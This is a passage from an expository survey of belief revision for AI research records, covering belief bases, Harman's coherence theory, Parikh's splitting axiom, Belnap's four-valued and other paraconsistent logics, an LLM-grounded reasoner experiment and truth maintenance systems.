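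Hansson shows that every partial meet contraction of AGM theory is a kernel contraction, but not the reverse. The additional kernel contractions can delete claims unnecessarily. Suppose the reasoner learns that R1 and R3 are both false, so it has to give up "R1 or R3". The kernels are {A, B} and {B, D}. Deleting B is enough, but the method also allows the reasoner to delete A from the first kernel and B from the second. Gärdenfors describes a further postulate of Hansson's, relevance, that rules this out. It allows the reasoner to delete a claim only if some list that contains all of the new base, and nothing outside the old one, doesn't imply the unwanted claim but would imply it with the deleted claim added. No such list exists for A. Any such list would contain D, which was kept, and adding A would make a difference only if the list also contained B. But B and D already imply R3.

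Bases also handle an already inconsistent record better. An inconsistent belief set contains every claim, but the base {A, B, C, D, O} still contains only five. The only kernel of the contradiction is {A, B, C, O}, so the reasoner can delete one of those four claims and keep D. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) favour bases because they tolerate inconsistency and because a finite list suits a finite machine. Hansson (1992, *In defense of base contraction*) sees their main advantage as being able to account for repeated changes of belief. Almeida and Casals think the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into real agents.

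### What bases cost

The main drawback of bases is that the result of revising one depends on how the reasoner happened to write its claims down. The three bases below have the same consequences, but revising them after learning that A is false gives different results.

| Base | What is left without A | Results that still follow |
|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | B; C; D | R3, R4 |
| "A and B"; C; D | C; D | R4 |
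| A; B; C; D; R1 | B; C; D; R1 | all five |

In the second row, the reasoner copied A and B from the same paper into a single entry, so dropping A also drops B. Splitting entries into their smallest parts mostly avoids this nuisance.

The third row is more worrying, because it resembles what a research agent does when it saves a finding to its notes for the next session. If the agent saves R1 without recording where it came from, R1 becomes an item on the list like any measurement. Giving up A then changes nothing else. R1 stays, and so do R2 and R5, since they follow from R1 and the other premises. A belief base gives the right answer only if the reasoner keeps its conclusions off the list or labels them as conclusions.

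Bases can also lose too much. In the swan example, deleting the general claim leaves no weaker claim about the other swans unless somebody adds one. There may also be too many kernels to list. If a theorem uses 20 lemmas and each lemma follows from either of two premises, the theorem has 2^20 kernels, or about a million.

### Standing reasons or general fit

The choice between these responses is part of an older dispute in philosophy. According to foundations theories, a reasoner should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. According to coherence theories, a reasoner may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with the reasoner's other beliefs, and should change as little as possible when something doesn't fit. Belief sets reflect the coherence view, while belief bases are closer to the foundations view.

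Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). As Feldman (1989) summarises the argument in a review of the book, people generally can't remember why they came to believe things, and they shouldn't try to, because it would fill their minds with information they don't need. Harman calls the underlying principle clutter avoidance. A foundations theory would therefore require people to abandon most of what they believe, which is implausible. Harman concludes that people should abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good.

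If a reasoner knows that R1 came from A and B, and learns that A is false, it positively believes that its reason for R1 was no good, so Harman's theory also allows it to drop R1. Gärdenfors, who favours coherence in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992, first published in 1990), similarly holds that when we discover that a measuring instrument is malfunctioning, we must give up the beliefs that rested on it. The two sides disagree mainly about beliefs whose reasons the reasoner has lost. If the log contains R1 but no note of its origin, a foundations theory requires the reasoner to drop R1 at once, even before anyone doubts A. Harman would let it keep R1, even after A is found to be false, as long as it doesn't know that the two were connected.

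Gärdenfors also objected to the effort that foundations theories require. Doyle quotes the claim that keeping track of sources is "intellectually extremely costly" and that the effort far outweighs the benefits. On this view, reasons are rarely withdrawn, so most beliefs would stay justified anyway. The entrenchment ordering can also represent reasons, as in the example of Oscar's hat, so they don't need to be stored separately.

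Doyle, who had built one of the first programs to store reasons for beliefs, replies that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches need. When each reason lists the beliefs it depends on, updating after a change takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that the reasons mention. Revision with a fixed entrenchment ordering can take time exponential in the size of the base. The ordering must also change as the reasoner draws new inferences, and AGM theory doesn't specify how. Doyle admits he has no precise analysis of how much computation changing the ordering takes, so he hasn't proved that storing reasons takes less. But his practical point seems right. A system that derives R1 from A and B can record the derivation in one line, while working out how R1 changes a ranking of all its beliefs is a much larger job.

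Doyle also shows that the ordering doesn't reliably identify the reasons for a belief. The best definition available to Gärdenfors, from Wolfgang Spohn, counts p as a reason for q if the reasoner loses q whenever it gives up p. This fails when a belief has more than one support. In the example log, the reasoner can give up either D or R1 and still keep R4, because the other still supports it. By Spohn's definition neither is a reason for R4, although the log contains a derivation from each. The definition also allows circular reasons.

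*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994) proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Pollock and Gillies later argued, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, that no account can work if it considers only a set of beliefs and their logical relations, because rational revision depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. The equivalence result probably matters less to a designer than it first appears, because the information that the foundations theory needs is much easier to obtain. A system produces derivations as it works, but it does not produce the entrenchment orderings that the coherence theory needs.

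### Which of Harman's arguments apply to a machine

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, identifies a recurring form of argument in Harman's book, which is that one way of revising beliefs must be rational because the alternative is too hard. Whether such an argument works depends on the reasoner. A method that is too hard for a person may be easy for a computer, so each argument needs to be checked again for AI reasoners.

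The argument that keeping track of premises takes too much memory mostly fails. If a system stores a million conclusions, each with a list of five premises, and uses eight bytes to identify each premise, the lists take up only 40 megabytes. They needn't distract a language model either, because a separate program can follow them. Gärdenfors's claim that reasons are rarely withdrawn is also weaker for a system with a long record. If each premise independently has a 1% chance of being false, a record of 500 premises almost certainly contains a false one.

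Other parts of Harman's case hold up well. Like a person, a machine can't store every consequence of its beliefs, so it still needs a principle for leaving out trivial ones. Harman also objected to revising beliefs by updating probabilities, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims. Assigning a probability to every combination of 100 yes-or-no claims would take about 10^30 numbers, so any practical system has to assume that many of its claims are independent.

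The argument from forgotten reasons still applies in a different form, because recorded derivations are incomplete. Earlier results influence later ones in ways that aren't recorded, and a language model may also rely on something it learned in training and can't trace. Some entries will therefore have no recorded reason, and others will have only a partial one.

Suppose a record has 1,000 results, 100 of them have no stored derivation, and 2% of all results depend on a false premise. A strict foundations policy would drop all 100 to remove the roughly two that depend on a false premise, while a strict coherence policy would keep all 100, including those two. It would be better to keep the 100, mark them as untraced, and check them before using them for anything important.

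Feldman's objection to Harman, that a belief can acquire a new justification after the old one is forgotten, supports something like this compromise. For example, Feldman no longer remembers how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are usually right and that nobody has recently corrected him. A belief that next Sunday will be sunny would be unjustified if he had no forecast and no such track record.

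A machine can measure its track record by re-deriving a random sample of its untraced results. If nearly all of them turn out to be correct, it has some reason to trust the rest. But this wouldn't justify keeping R1 once it knows that R1 came from A, because most of the sampled results would have sound premises.

Doyle suggests combining the two theories by giving every belief a default reason, which holds as long as nobody has directly challenged that belief. The belief then persists, as Harman wanted, but the system still works with reasons. In a research record, only entries whose derivations are missing should get this default. If every entry had one, R1 would survive the discovery that A is false, because that discovery challenges A directly but not R1.

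Doyle also separates recording reasons from acting on them. A system can store every derivation and still decide, case by case, whether losing a premise justifies the work of rechecking everything that depends on it. This is a good argument for recording derivations even if one sympathises with Harman, since the system doesn't have to act on them and often couldn't reconstruct them later.

Harman also argues that when a reasoner has neither the time nor the ability to find the source of an inconsistency, it may do better to keep the inconsistent beliefs for a while and avoid exploiting the conflict. This applies equally to machines.

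### Keeping a repair within one subject

A reasoner that stores its derivations can tell which conclusions a dropped premise supported. It can also divide its record by subject, so that a mistake about one subject doesn't disturb its beliefs about another. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) formalizes the second idea.

Let L be the reasoner's vocabulary, a set of atomic claims from which it builds all its others using "and", "or" and "not". Divide L into two parts, L1 and L2, with nothing in common. These parts split a belief set K if K = Cn({x, y}), where x uses only the vocabulary of L1 and y uses only that of L2. Parikh proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, so there is a definite answer to how many separate subjects it covers. The condition on revision, called axiom P, is that if L1 and L2 split K in this way, and the new claim z uses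 only L1, then

K∗z = (Cn(x) ∗′ z) + y

where ∗′ is revision within L1. The reasoner revises its beliefs about the first subject and carries over the rest unchanged.

In Parikh's example, someone believes that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, and nothing else. They then meet Susan and find that she isn't beautiful. Parikh's axiom P requires them to keep believing that Barbara is rich. It therefore rules out discarding the whole record after a conflict, which the AGM postulates permit. Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, extend the splitting theorem to infinite sets of claims. They also note that partial meet revision, the standard AGM method, can violate axiom P.

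In the example log, the vocabulary is the four premises, and O is the claim that A, B and C are not all true. The record splits into {A, B, C} and {D}, and O concerns only the first part, so the revision keeps D and R4. Splitting the record can also greatly reduce computation. If a record with 40 premises splits into ten subjects with four premises each, revising within one subject involves 16 combinations of true and false instead of about a trillion.

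Splitting doesn't solve the problem of dependent conclusions and can make it worse. Suppose R1 has its own symbol, and the reasoner believes A, B and R1 and stores the step as "if A and B, then R1". The step adds nothing to these beliefs, because it already follows from R1, so the belief set splits into three separate subjects. When the reasoner learns that A is false, axiom P requires it to keep R1. Parikh says that Barbara's wealth would be connected with Susan's looks if Barbara had made her money as Susan's agent. But if the reasoner writes the connection as "if Susan is beautiful, then Barbara is rich", the two still count as unconnected under the formal condition, for the same reason.

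Choosing a different vocabulary can fix some of these cases. Parikh's children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together, and Parikh believes that neither is home. Parikh then finds Uma at home. If the atomic claims are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", Parikh should still believe that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is", Parikh should conclude that Vikram is home too. The second vocabulary is clearly better, but choosing it requires knowing that the children travel together. A designer who knew which claims in a record were connected could simply store the connections.

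Splitting can also fail because subjects share vocabulary. Suppose a laboratory believes that either its thermometer is faulty or sample 1 is impure, and that either its thermometer is faulty or sample 2 is impure. The samples may be unrelated, but the belief set no longer splits because the thermometer appears in both beliefs. Axiom P then doesn't protect beliefs about sample 2 when the laboratory revises its beliefs about sample 1. A research record in a single field could easily have so many shared instruments, constants and definitions that it forms one large subject, in which case the axiom protects none of its beliefs.

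New information can also connect separate subjects. Parikh imagines someone who believes that, of the countries Saturnia and Urania, the first is hot and the second is cold, and who then learns that their climates are very similar. This person must give up at least one of the old beliefs, and axiom P doesn't determine which.

Chopra and Parikh's later paper, *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*, uses a partial splitting, in which subjects can overlap instead of having to be completely separate. The beliefs about each subject can then be consistent with one another even when the whole record contains a contradiction. To answer questions coherently from such a record, the model uses a four-valued logic, in which a claim can be true, false, both or neither.

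## Paraconsistent logics: reasoning from a record that contains a contradiction

The four-valued logic in Chopra and Parikh's model is paraconsistent, which means that a contradiction in it does not imply every statement. A reasoner using such a logic can keep drawing conclusions from a record it knows is inconsistent. It doesn't have to accept dialetheism, the separate and more controversial view that some contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most paraconsistent logics do not involve that view.

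### Reasons to keep an inconsistent record

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives the best-known case of reasonable inconsistency. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and so believes that at least one claim in this book is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

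A reasoner with a large record is in the same position. If 1,000 independent entries are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the expected number of false entries is ten. The reasoner has good grounds to accept each entry, and even better grounds to accept that some are false. Dropping a few doubtful entries would barely change this.

One objection is that the probabilities are consistent, and the conflict appears only when the reasoner accepts each probable claim outright and then joins the accepted claims with "and". Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, agrees that joining accepted claims this way is unreliable but tries to keep a weakened version of the rule. Weakening the rule seems right for a research record. If a conclusion needs five of the 1,000 entries, the probability that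 all five are true is still 95%, so combining a few entries is fairly safe, but combining hundreds is not.

Scientists may also need to keep using an inconsistent theory until someone can repair it. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also relies on Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons do radiate. Physicists used the theory anyway, and nobody inferred arbitrary claims about electrons from the contradiction.

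The preface conflict involves all 1,000 entries, so it doesn't help locate the mistakes, and the reasoner may have to tolerate it permanently. The conflict in the example log involves only A, B, C and O, so it is worth investigating, and the reasoner needs to tolerate it only until the investigation ends.

### Four values: true, false, both and neither

In *How a computer should think* (1977), the logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions by deduction from what its sources have told it. The logic it uses, first-degree entailment, already existed. According to *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (Martins, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), Belnap's contribution was to interpret it as a logic for incomplete and contradictory information.

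The computer keeps reports for a claim separate from reports against it. As Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, explain, the two are independent, because one source may affirm what another denies, and a lack of reports for a claim is not a report against it. A claim can therefore have any of four values:

- T (told true): there are only reports for it.
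- F (told false): there are only reports against it.
- B (both): there are reports for it and reports against it.
- N (neither): there are no reports.

Negation swaps the reports for and against, so it turns T into F and F into T but leaves B and N unchanged. "p and q" has support if both parts do, and it has opposition if at least one part has opposition. "p or q" has support if at least one part does, and it has opposition only if both parts have opposition. These rules give the following tables, with the values of p on the left and q along the top.

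| p and q | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | B | N | F |
| **B** | B | B | F | F |
| **N** | N | F | N | F |
| **F** | F | F | F | F |

| p or q | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | T | T | T |
| **B** | T | B | T | B |
| **N** | T | T | N | N |
| **F** | T | B | N | F |

The oddest entry is probably the F for "p and q" when p is B and q is N. The report against p counts against the conjunction, and nothing supports the conjunction because there is no report for q.

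An inference is valid in this logic if its conclusion is T or B whenever all its premises are. The argument for explosion derived "p or q" from p, and then used disjunctive syllogism to derive q from "p or q" and not-p. If p is B and q is F, then "p or q" and not-p are both B but the conclusion is F, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid. It relies on not-p ruling out p, and not-p doesn't rule out p if the record supports both.

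Losing disjunctive syllogism is a serious drawback, because people use it whenever they reason by elimination. Suppose an engineer knows that a fault is in the sensor or the software, and then finds that it is not in the sensor. The engineer should conclude that it is in the software, but this inference is not valid in Belnap's logic, even if nobody has disputed the claim about the sensor. The logic also has no implication that supports modus ponens, the step from p and "if p, then q" to q. The nearest substitute for "if p, then q" is "not-p or q", and deriving q from that and p requires disjunctive syllogism.

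A reasoner also needs disjunctive syllogism to argue backwards from a failed prediction. Suppose it has stored "A, B and C are not all true, or R2 is true". When it learns that R2 is false, a classical reasoner concludes that A, B and C are not all true. That step is invalid in Belnap's logic, so a reasoner that uses this logic to avoid explosion loses the inference it needs to trace the contradiction to its source.

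LP, the "logic of paradox" that Graham Priest published in 1979, uses the same tables without the value N. Explosion fails at the same step, and modus ponens fails when p is B and q is F, because "not-p or q" is then B. Dropping N lets LP keep every logical truth of classical logic, such as "p or not-p". Belnap's logic has no logical truths, since a compound claim whose parts all have the value N also has the value N. N seems valuable for a research record, because an agent needs to distinguish a question on which its results conflict from one that it has never examined.

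Four values may be too few for a team of agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* gives an example in which several of Belnap's computers report to a server. If one reports that a claim is only true and another reports that it is both true and false, none of the four values can represent both reports. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) proposes a fifth value for a different purpose, to represent claims that nobody can ever know.

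### The example log under four values

Since Belnap's logic lacks modus ponens, a reasoner using it cannot derive the results in the example log from stored "if, then" claims. The reasoner can instead treat each step as a rule to apply. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* traces this idea to a 1976 paper by Shapiro and Wand, who held that an implication in a question-answering system should also work as an inference rule. Suppose the reasoner applies each step's rule by recording support for the conclusion when all the premises have support.

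| Claim | Support | Opposition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | stored as premises | none | T |
| R1 | A and B | none | T |
| R2 | R1 and C | O | B |
| R3 | B and D | none | T |
| R4 | R1; also D | none | T |
| R5 | R2 and R3 | none | T |

The contradiction doesn't make every statement follow, and the reasoner can see that R2 is in dispute. But R5 has the value T, exactly like R4, even though R5 depends on R2 and R4 doesn't. The rule required only that R2 have support, so the opposition to R2 made no difference. Anything the agent later builds on R5 will also have the value T.

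If R5 were just the claim "R2 and R3", it would have the value B, because the table gives B for the conjunction of B and T. But most research results go beyond the conjunction of their premises, so the table doesn't carry the B over to them, and the warning is lost after one step. Assigning B to R5 anyway would also be a mistake, because it would record evidence against R5 that nobody has. R5 needs a different mark, one showing that its support depends on a disputed claim. Belnap's logic prevents explosion but doesn't provide this mark.

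The premises aren't flagged either. A, B and C all keep the value T, although at least one of them must be false if O is true. The reasoner could instead store O as the claim that A, B and C are not all true. At least one of the three must then have the value B, but the tables don't determine which.

### Marking claims as consistent

A less drastic approach is to keep the classical rules for claims that nobody disputes. Newton da Costa started this line of work in Brazil in the 1960s, and it led to the logics of formal inconsistency. These logics have an extra operator, ∘, and ∘p means that p behaves consistently. Two conditions define them:

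- p and ¬p do not in general imply q.
- ∘p, p and ¬p together always imply q.

The argument for explosion still fails at its fourth line, unless the reasoner also has ∘p. Adding ∘p also restores disjunctive syllogism. Suppose the reasoner has "p or q", ¬p and ∘p. If q holds, there is nothing to prove. If p holds, the reasoner has ∘p, p and ¬p, which together imply everything, including q. So the engineer can blame the software after marking the claim about the sensor as consistent.

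In C1, the first of da Costa's systems, ∘p is short for ¬(p ∧ ¬p). C1 contains all of classical logic that doesn't involve negation, so modus ponens works and the reasoner can derive R1 to R5 from stored implications, which it could not do in Belnap's logic or LP. To infer ¬p from "if p, then q" and ¬q, the reasoner still needs the mark ∘q.

In the example log, the reasoner would have to mark R2 as consistent to infer from O that A, B and C are not all true. But the record supports both R2 and its negation, so marking it as consistent would restore explosion. The reasoner has to withdraw R2 before it can safely use O to look for the fault.

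Later systems called logics of evidence and truth add the operator ∘ to Belnap's four values, which gives six values because a true or false claim can be certified or uncertified. Martins and colleagues describe ∘ as a kind of certification by a user with the right privileges. A research system could certify a result after an independent check, and use classical logic only for certified results. Certifying too much is dangerous, because if the system certifies a false claim and later receives good evidence against it, every claim follows. The same mistake left uncertified would cause only a local conflict.

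### Reasoning from consistent parts

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed another approach in 1970. It keeps classical logic but applies it separately to each maximal consistent subset of the record, never to the whole record at once. Such a subset is consistent, but adding anything else from the record would make it inconsistent. With the derivation steps taken as given, A, B, C, D and O have four such subsets.

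| Subset | What it leaves out | Results that follow |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | O | all five |
| A, B, D, O | C | R1, R3, R4 |
| A, C, D, O | B | R4 |
| B, C, D, O | A | R3, R4 |

These subsets correspond to the four simple ways of repairing the log, but the reasoner doesn't have to choose one. Only R4 follows from every subset, so the reasoner can rely on R4 while it looks for the fault. R5 follows only from the one subset that supports R2, so this method does show that R5 depends on a disputed claim.

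Explosion fails here because no consistent subset contains both p and not-p. "p or q" follows from a subset that contains p, but not-p belongs to a different subset, so the reasoner never has both premises it needs to derive q. Disjunctive syllogism remains valid within each subset.

Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses five ways to use these subsets to define what follows from an inconsistent set of premises. The five definitions give quite different results in the example log.

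| Relation | A claim follows if | Results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Free | the premises that all the subsets share imply it | R4 |
| Strong | every subset implies it | R4 |
| C-based | every subset of the largest size implies it | R4 |
| Argued | some subset implies it and none implies its negation | R3, R4, R5 |
| Weak | at least one subset implies it | all five, and also not-R1 and not-R2 |

The first three never lead to an inconsistent set of conclusions. The argued relation never accepts a claim together with its negation, but it accepts R5, because nothing contradicts it, while rejecting R1 and R2, on which R5 depends. A research system should probably avoid it for that reason.

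The strong relation also has the hidden assumption that at most one of A, B and C is false. Each subset implies this because the subsets are as large as possible, so the reasoner would accept it as a conclusion. It could easily be wrong if A and B came from the same faulty instrument.

The strong relation handles the preface paradox badly. Suppose the record contains 1,000 entries and the claim that at least one of them is false. For each entry, there is a maximal consistent subset that leaves out only that entry, so no entry follows from every such subset, and the reasoner can no longer infer any of them. With Belnap's logic, the reasoner keeps every entry but can also join them into the claim that all 1,000 are true, which has a probability of 0.00004.

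Computation is also difficult, since 30 unrelated conflicts, each between two entries, produce 2^30 subsets, or about a billion. Ranking the premises can reduce the number that matter. In *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024), the reasoner draws conclusions only from the preferred subsets. If C is the least reliable of the four premises in conflict, the reasoner uses the subset without C and keeps R1, R3 and R4. But someone has to supply the ranking, which AGM theory also leaves open.

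#### Letting some claims pass between parts

Sometimes a reasoner needs to use both sides of a conflict in one calculation. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest's method, chunk and permeate, allows this under strict control. The reasoner divides its claims into consistent chunks, Σ1, Σ2 and so on, and specifies a set ρ(j, i) of claims that may pass from chunk j to chunk i. It then works in rounds:

- In round 0, it derives everything that follows within each chunk, so Σi⁰ = Cn(Σi).
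- In each later round, it adds to chunk i every permitted claim from the other chunks, and derives what follows: Σiⁿ⁺¹ = Cn(Σiⁿ ∪ ⋃j (Σjⁿ ∩ ρ(j, i))).
- The answers are the claims that eventually appear in one chosen chunk.

The main example is the early calculus. To find the slope of x², one takes a tiny change in x, called dx, and computes ((x + dx)² − x²)/dx = 2x + dx. Dividing by dx requires that it not be zero, but one then sets it to zero to get the correct answer, 2x. In the reconstruction, the first chunk contains the claim that dx is not zero, and the second contains the claim that it is zero. Only the equation "slope = 2x + dx" passes from the first to the second. The two claims about dx are never in the same chunk, so the reasoner can't use them together to derive arbitrary conclusions.

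The reasoner can use all of classical logic within each chunk, but the method works only if it chooses well which results to pass between chunks. Brown and Priest could choose well because mathematicians already knew which answers the calculus should give. An agent that has just discovered a conflict usually doesn't know what its own results should be. If it lets both sides of the conflict into the same chunk, every statement becomes derivable there.

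#### Using the classical rules provisionally

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, let the reasoner take each disjunctive syllogism step on the condition that certain claims are not contradictory. If a contradiction turns up later, the reasoner withdraws the steps whose conditions have failed.

Suppose the example log stores its derivation steps as claims of the form "not-D or R4". The reasoner derives R4 from D on the condition that D is not contradictory. It derives R3 on the condition that neither B nor D is contradictory, and R5 on a much longer list of conditions. When O arrives, the reasoner can work out that at least one of A, B, C, R1 and R2 is contradictory, but not which. A cautious strategy is to withdraw every conclusion that relied on any of them. The reasoner would then withdraw R1, R2, R3 and R5, but keep R4 because of its separate derivation from D.

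This agrees with the strong relation here, as expected from Batens's *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms*, which shows that all the relations based on Rescher and Manor's subsets are adaptive logics, given a suitable reading of the premises. The adaptive version also attaches conditions to each step, which lets the reasoner identify which step to withdraw and why. In effect, these conditions avoid the problem with R5 by recording what each conclusion relied on.

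### Changing beliefs that are already inconsistent

Koji Tanaka pointed out in 2005 that AGM theory can't help with a record that is already inconsistent, because the theory is based on classical logic. An obvious remedy is to build belief sets with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. But the reasoner can then respond to O by adding it and removing nothing. This meets all the AGM revision postulates except consistency, so only the consistency postulate still requires the reasoner to give anything up.

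Priest's *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2001) treats consistency as one virtue of a body of beliefs among others, such as simplicity. The reasoner weighs these virtues against each other and may keep a contradiction if removing it would weaken the others too much. Physicists treated Bohr's atom in roughly this way. The approach is hard to implement because someone must decide how much loss of simplicity would justify keeping a contradiction.

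Rafael Testa, Marcelo Coniglio and Márcio Ribeiro (2017) stay closer to AGM theory. Their framework lets the reasoner reverse the order of the Levi identity by adding O first and giving up ¬O afterwards. In between, its beliefs are contradictory but, unlike in classical AGM theory, still usable, so it can examine the conflict before choosing what to drop.

One version of the framework uses the consistency operator, ∘. Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026) explain in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* that a reasoner that accepts ∘p can no longer give up p, and that its beliefs become trivial if it then adds ¬p. They read ∘p as unwillingness to change one's opinion about p. Their example is a mathematical conjecture, which must be either true or false but not both, and whose status is permanent once somebody proves or refutes it.

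The example fits theorems better than it fits records of theorems. A system can store a proof that contains a sign error, as OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts illustrate, and a permanent mark would then protect the mistake. A mark the system can remove after a failed check seems safer, though it gives weaker guarantees.

### A Belnap computer that consults a language model

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 paper, presents a reasoner of this kind. The reasoner gets its information about basic claims from a language model. For each claim, it separately queries whether the model can verify the claim and whether the model can refute it, repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The two majority answers together give one of Belnap's four values, which the reasoner stores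 so that it can't change during a derivation.

The experiments used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two tests of factual knowledge, GPQA and SimpleQA. Half the answers were correct. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged the answers, using either the two separate questions or a single question about whether the answer was true. The table gives the results for the three larger models. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to true and false claims.

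| Test | Two questions: macro-F1 | Share of claims judged | One question: macro-F1 | Share of claims judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 | 100% |
| SimpleQA | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 | 100% |

The two-question method scored higher but gave no verdict on the roughly 40% of claims with the values "both" or "neither". The comparison is therefore not quite fair, because the one-question method had to judge the hard claims too. The one-question method might have gained as much by skipping the claims it was least confident about. The two-question method also took more than twice as long.

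On GPQA, the larger models both verified and refuted 30% of the claims. These questions have definite answers, so a "both" value reflects the model's inconsistency and not a real dispute. The rate also varies widely between models. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, GPT models gave contradictory answers to about 59% of the claims and Claude models to about 20%. A research system should not treat a "both" value of this kind as a disagreement between two independent instruments.

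Allen and colleagues then tested the whole reasoner on 228 statements about medicines, 28 of them general rules and 200 of them facts. They had deliberately made some of the rules false, including the rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner combined this rule with the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and concluded that Valium is not addictive. The model refuted this conclusion, so it had both support and opposition.

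The reasoner derived 712 new statements and found 92 contradictions, 25 of them about opioids it had inferred to be non-addictive. The contradictions did not spread to unrelated claims. The run took 760 seconds, and the purely logical part of deriving the new statements took 0.006 seconds, so almost all the time spent reasoning with contradictions went to consulting the model.

This is a good demonstration that the method works, but an easy test, because the planted errors concern well-known medicines. The paper points out that a model can neither verify nor refute a claim about an unfamiliar item such as "compound7". New research results are also unfamiliar, so the model would often return "neither" when an agent most needs a check.

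The problem with R5 also remains. A rule in this system applies whenever the record contains its premises. If another rule derived "long-term use is safe" from "Valium is not addictive", the new conclusion would carry no warning unless the model also refuted it. Allen and colleagues argue that the reasoner can identify which conclusions depend on disputed claims, but they leave to future work a full analysis of how errors spread.

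### Whether tolerance removes the pressure to repair

Allen and colleagues regard contradictory values as legitimate states, "not errors requiring repair". That is reasonable for a report on what a language model will say, but worrying for a research record. If a contradiction does no visible harm, the reasoner may never look for its cause. In the example log, it could keep both O and R2 indefinitely and go on building on R5.

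Defenders of tolerance can reply that explosion was never much of an incentive, because a classical reasoner that hasn't detected the conflict has no reason to fix it. Explosion also doesn't help anyone find the fault, whereas the value "both" at least identifies a claim that needs attention.

The better reason to repair the record is that at least one of A, B, C and O is false, and work based on a false claim is likely to go wrong. That reason holds in any logic. A reasoner can also tolerate some contradictions without tolerating all of them. Makinson looks for criteria for when an inconsistent set of beliefs may reasonably be retained. One sensible criterion would be how precisely the conflict locates the error. By that standard, the reasoner could leave the preface conflict alone but should investigate O.

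These replies refute the claim that tolerating contradictions must lead to neglecting them. They don't show that a system will make repairs, because nothing in the logics requires it to. Nobody seems to have measured whether systems do, and Allen and colleagues list a comparison of paraconsistent and classical reasoning on the same model-based claims as future work. A designer could separately add pressure to make repairs, for example by keeping a list of disputed claims and refusing to publish any result that depends on one. To enforce that rule, the system would need a record of what each result depends on.

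## Truth maintenance systems: recording reasons and retracting what depended on them

A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that stores the justification for each conclusion and works out which conclusions still have support. Because it stores the link from R2 to R5, it can mark R5 as relying on a disputed claim, which Belnap's logic could not do. It also implements foundations theories, since it accepts a conclusion only while some recorded reason for it holds.

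### Separating inference from bookkeeping

Programmers first kept such records to speed up search. In *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, Stallman and Sussman (1976) describe EL, a set of rules for analysing electronic circuits. EL records a justification for each fact it deduces, listing the rule and the earlier facts that produced it. A user can read the justifications to see how EL reached an answer. EL sometimes has to guess, for instance about which of three operating states a transistor is in, and it also needs the justifications when a contradiction shows that some guess was wrong.

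Ten such transistors have 59,049 (3^10) possible combinations of states. Suppose the program traces a contradiction through the justifications to its guesses about only two of them. It can then rule out all 6,561 combinations that contain that pair of guesses. This technique, called dependency-directed backtracking, also returns the program to one of the two guesses responsible, not simply to its latest guess.

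Recording dependencies can avoid much repeated computation even in a tiny problem, as de Kleer shows in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). Three unknowns, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. The program has to compute a slow function of each one and find the assignments in which the result for y differs from the other two results. Trying all eight assignments separately takes 24 of these computations. Always going back to the latest choice takes 14. A program that keeps its results and records what they depended on needs only six, one for each value of each unknown.

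A separate program, the problem solver, makes the inferences and reports each one to the TMS, which treats every claim as a symbol with no internal structure. If the solver infers "this wire conducts" from "this wire is copper" and "all copper conducts", the TMS stores three symbols and a note that the first follows from the other two. In an AI research system, the solver would be a language model with its tools, and the TMS could be an ordinary program. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites truth maintenance as a precedent for tying an agent's results to records of what they depend on.

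### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle's 1979 program turned this bookkeeping into a general-purpose system. Each claim has a node, which is either "in" (accepted) or "out" (not accepted). A node that is out isn't necessarily false, and a claim and its negation can both be out. Each justification for a node has two parts:

- an in-list of nodes that must be in;
- an out-list of nodes that must be out.

A justification is valid when both conditions hold, and a node is in when it has at least one valid justification. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. In the example log, R3's justification has B and D on its in-list and an empty out-list. R4 has two justifications, one from R1 and one from D.

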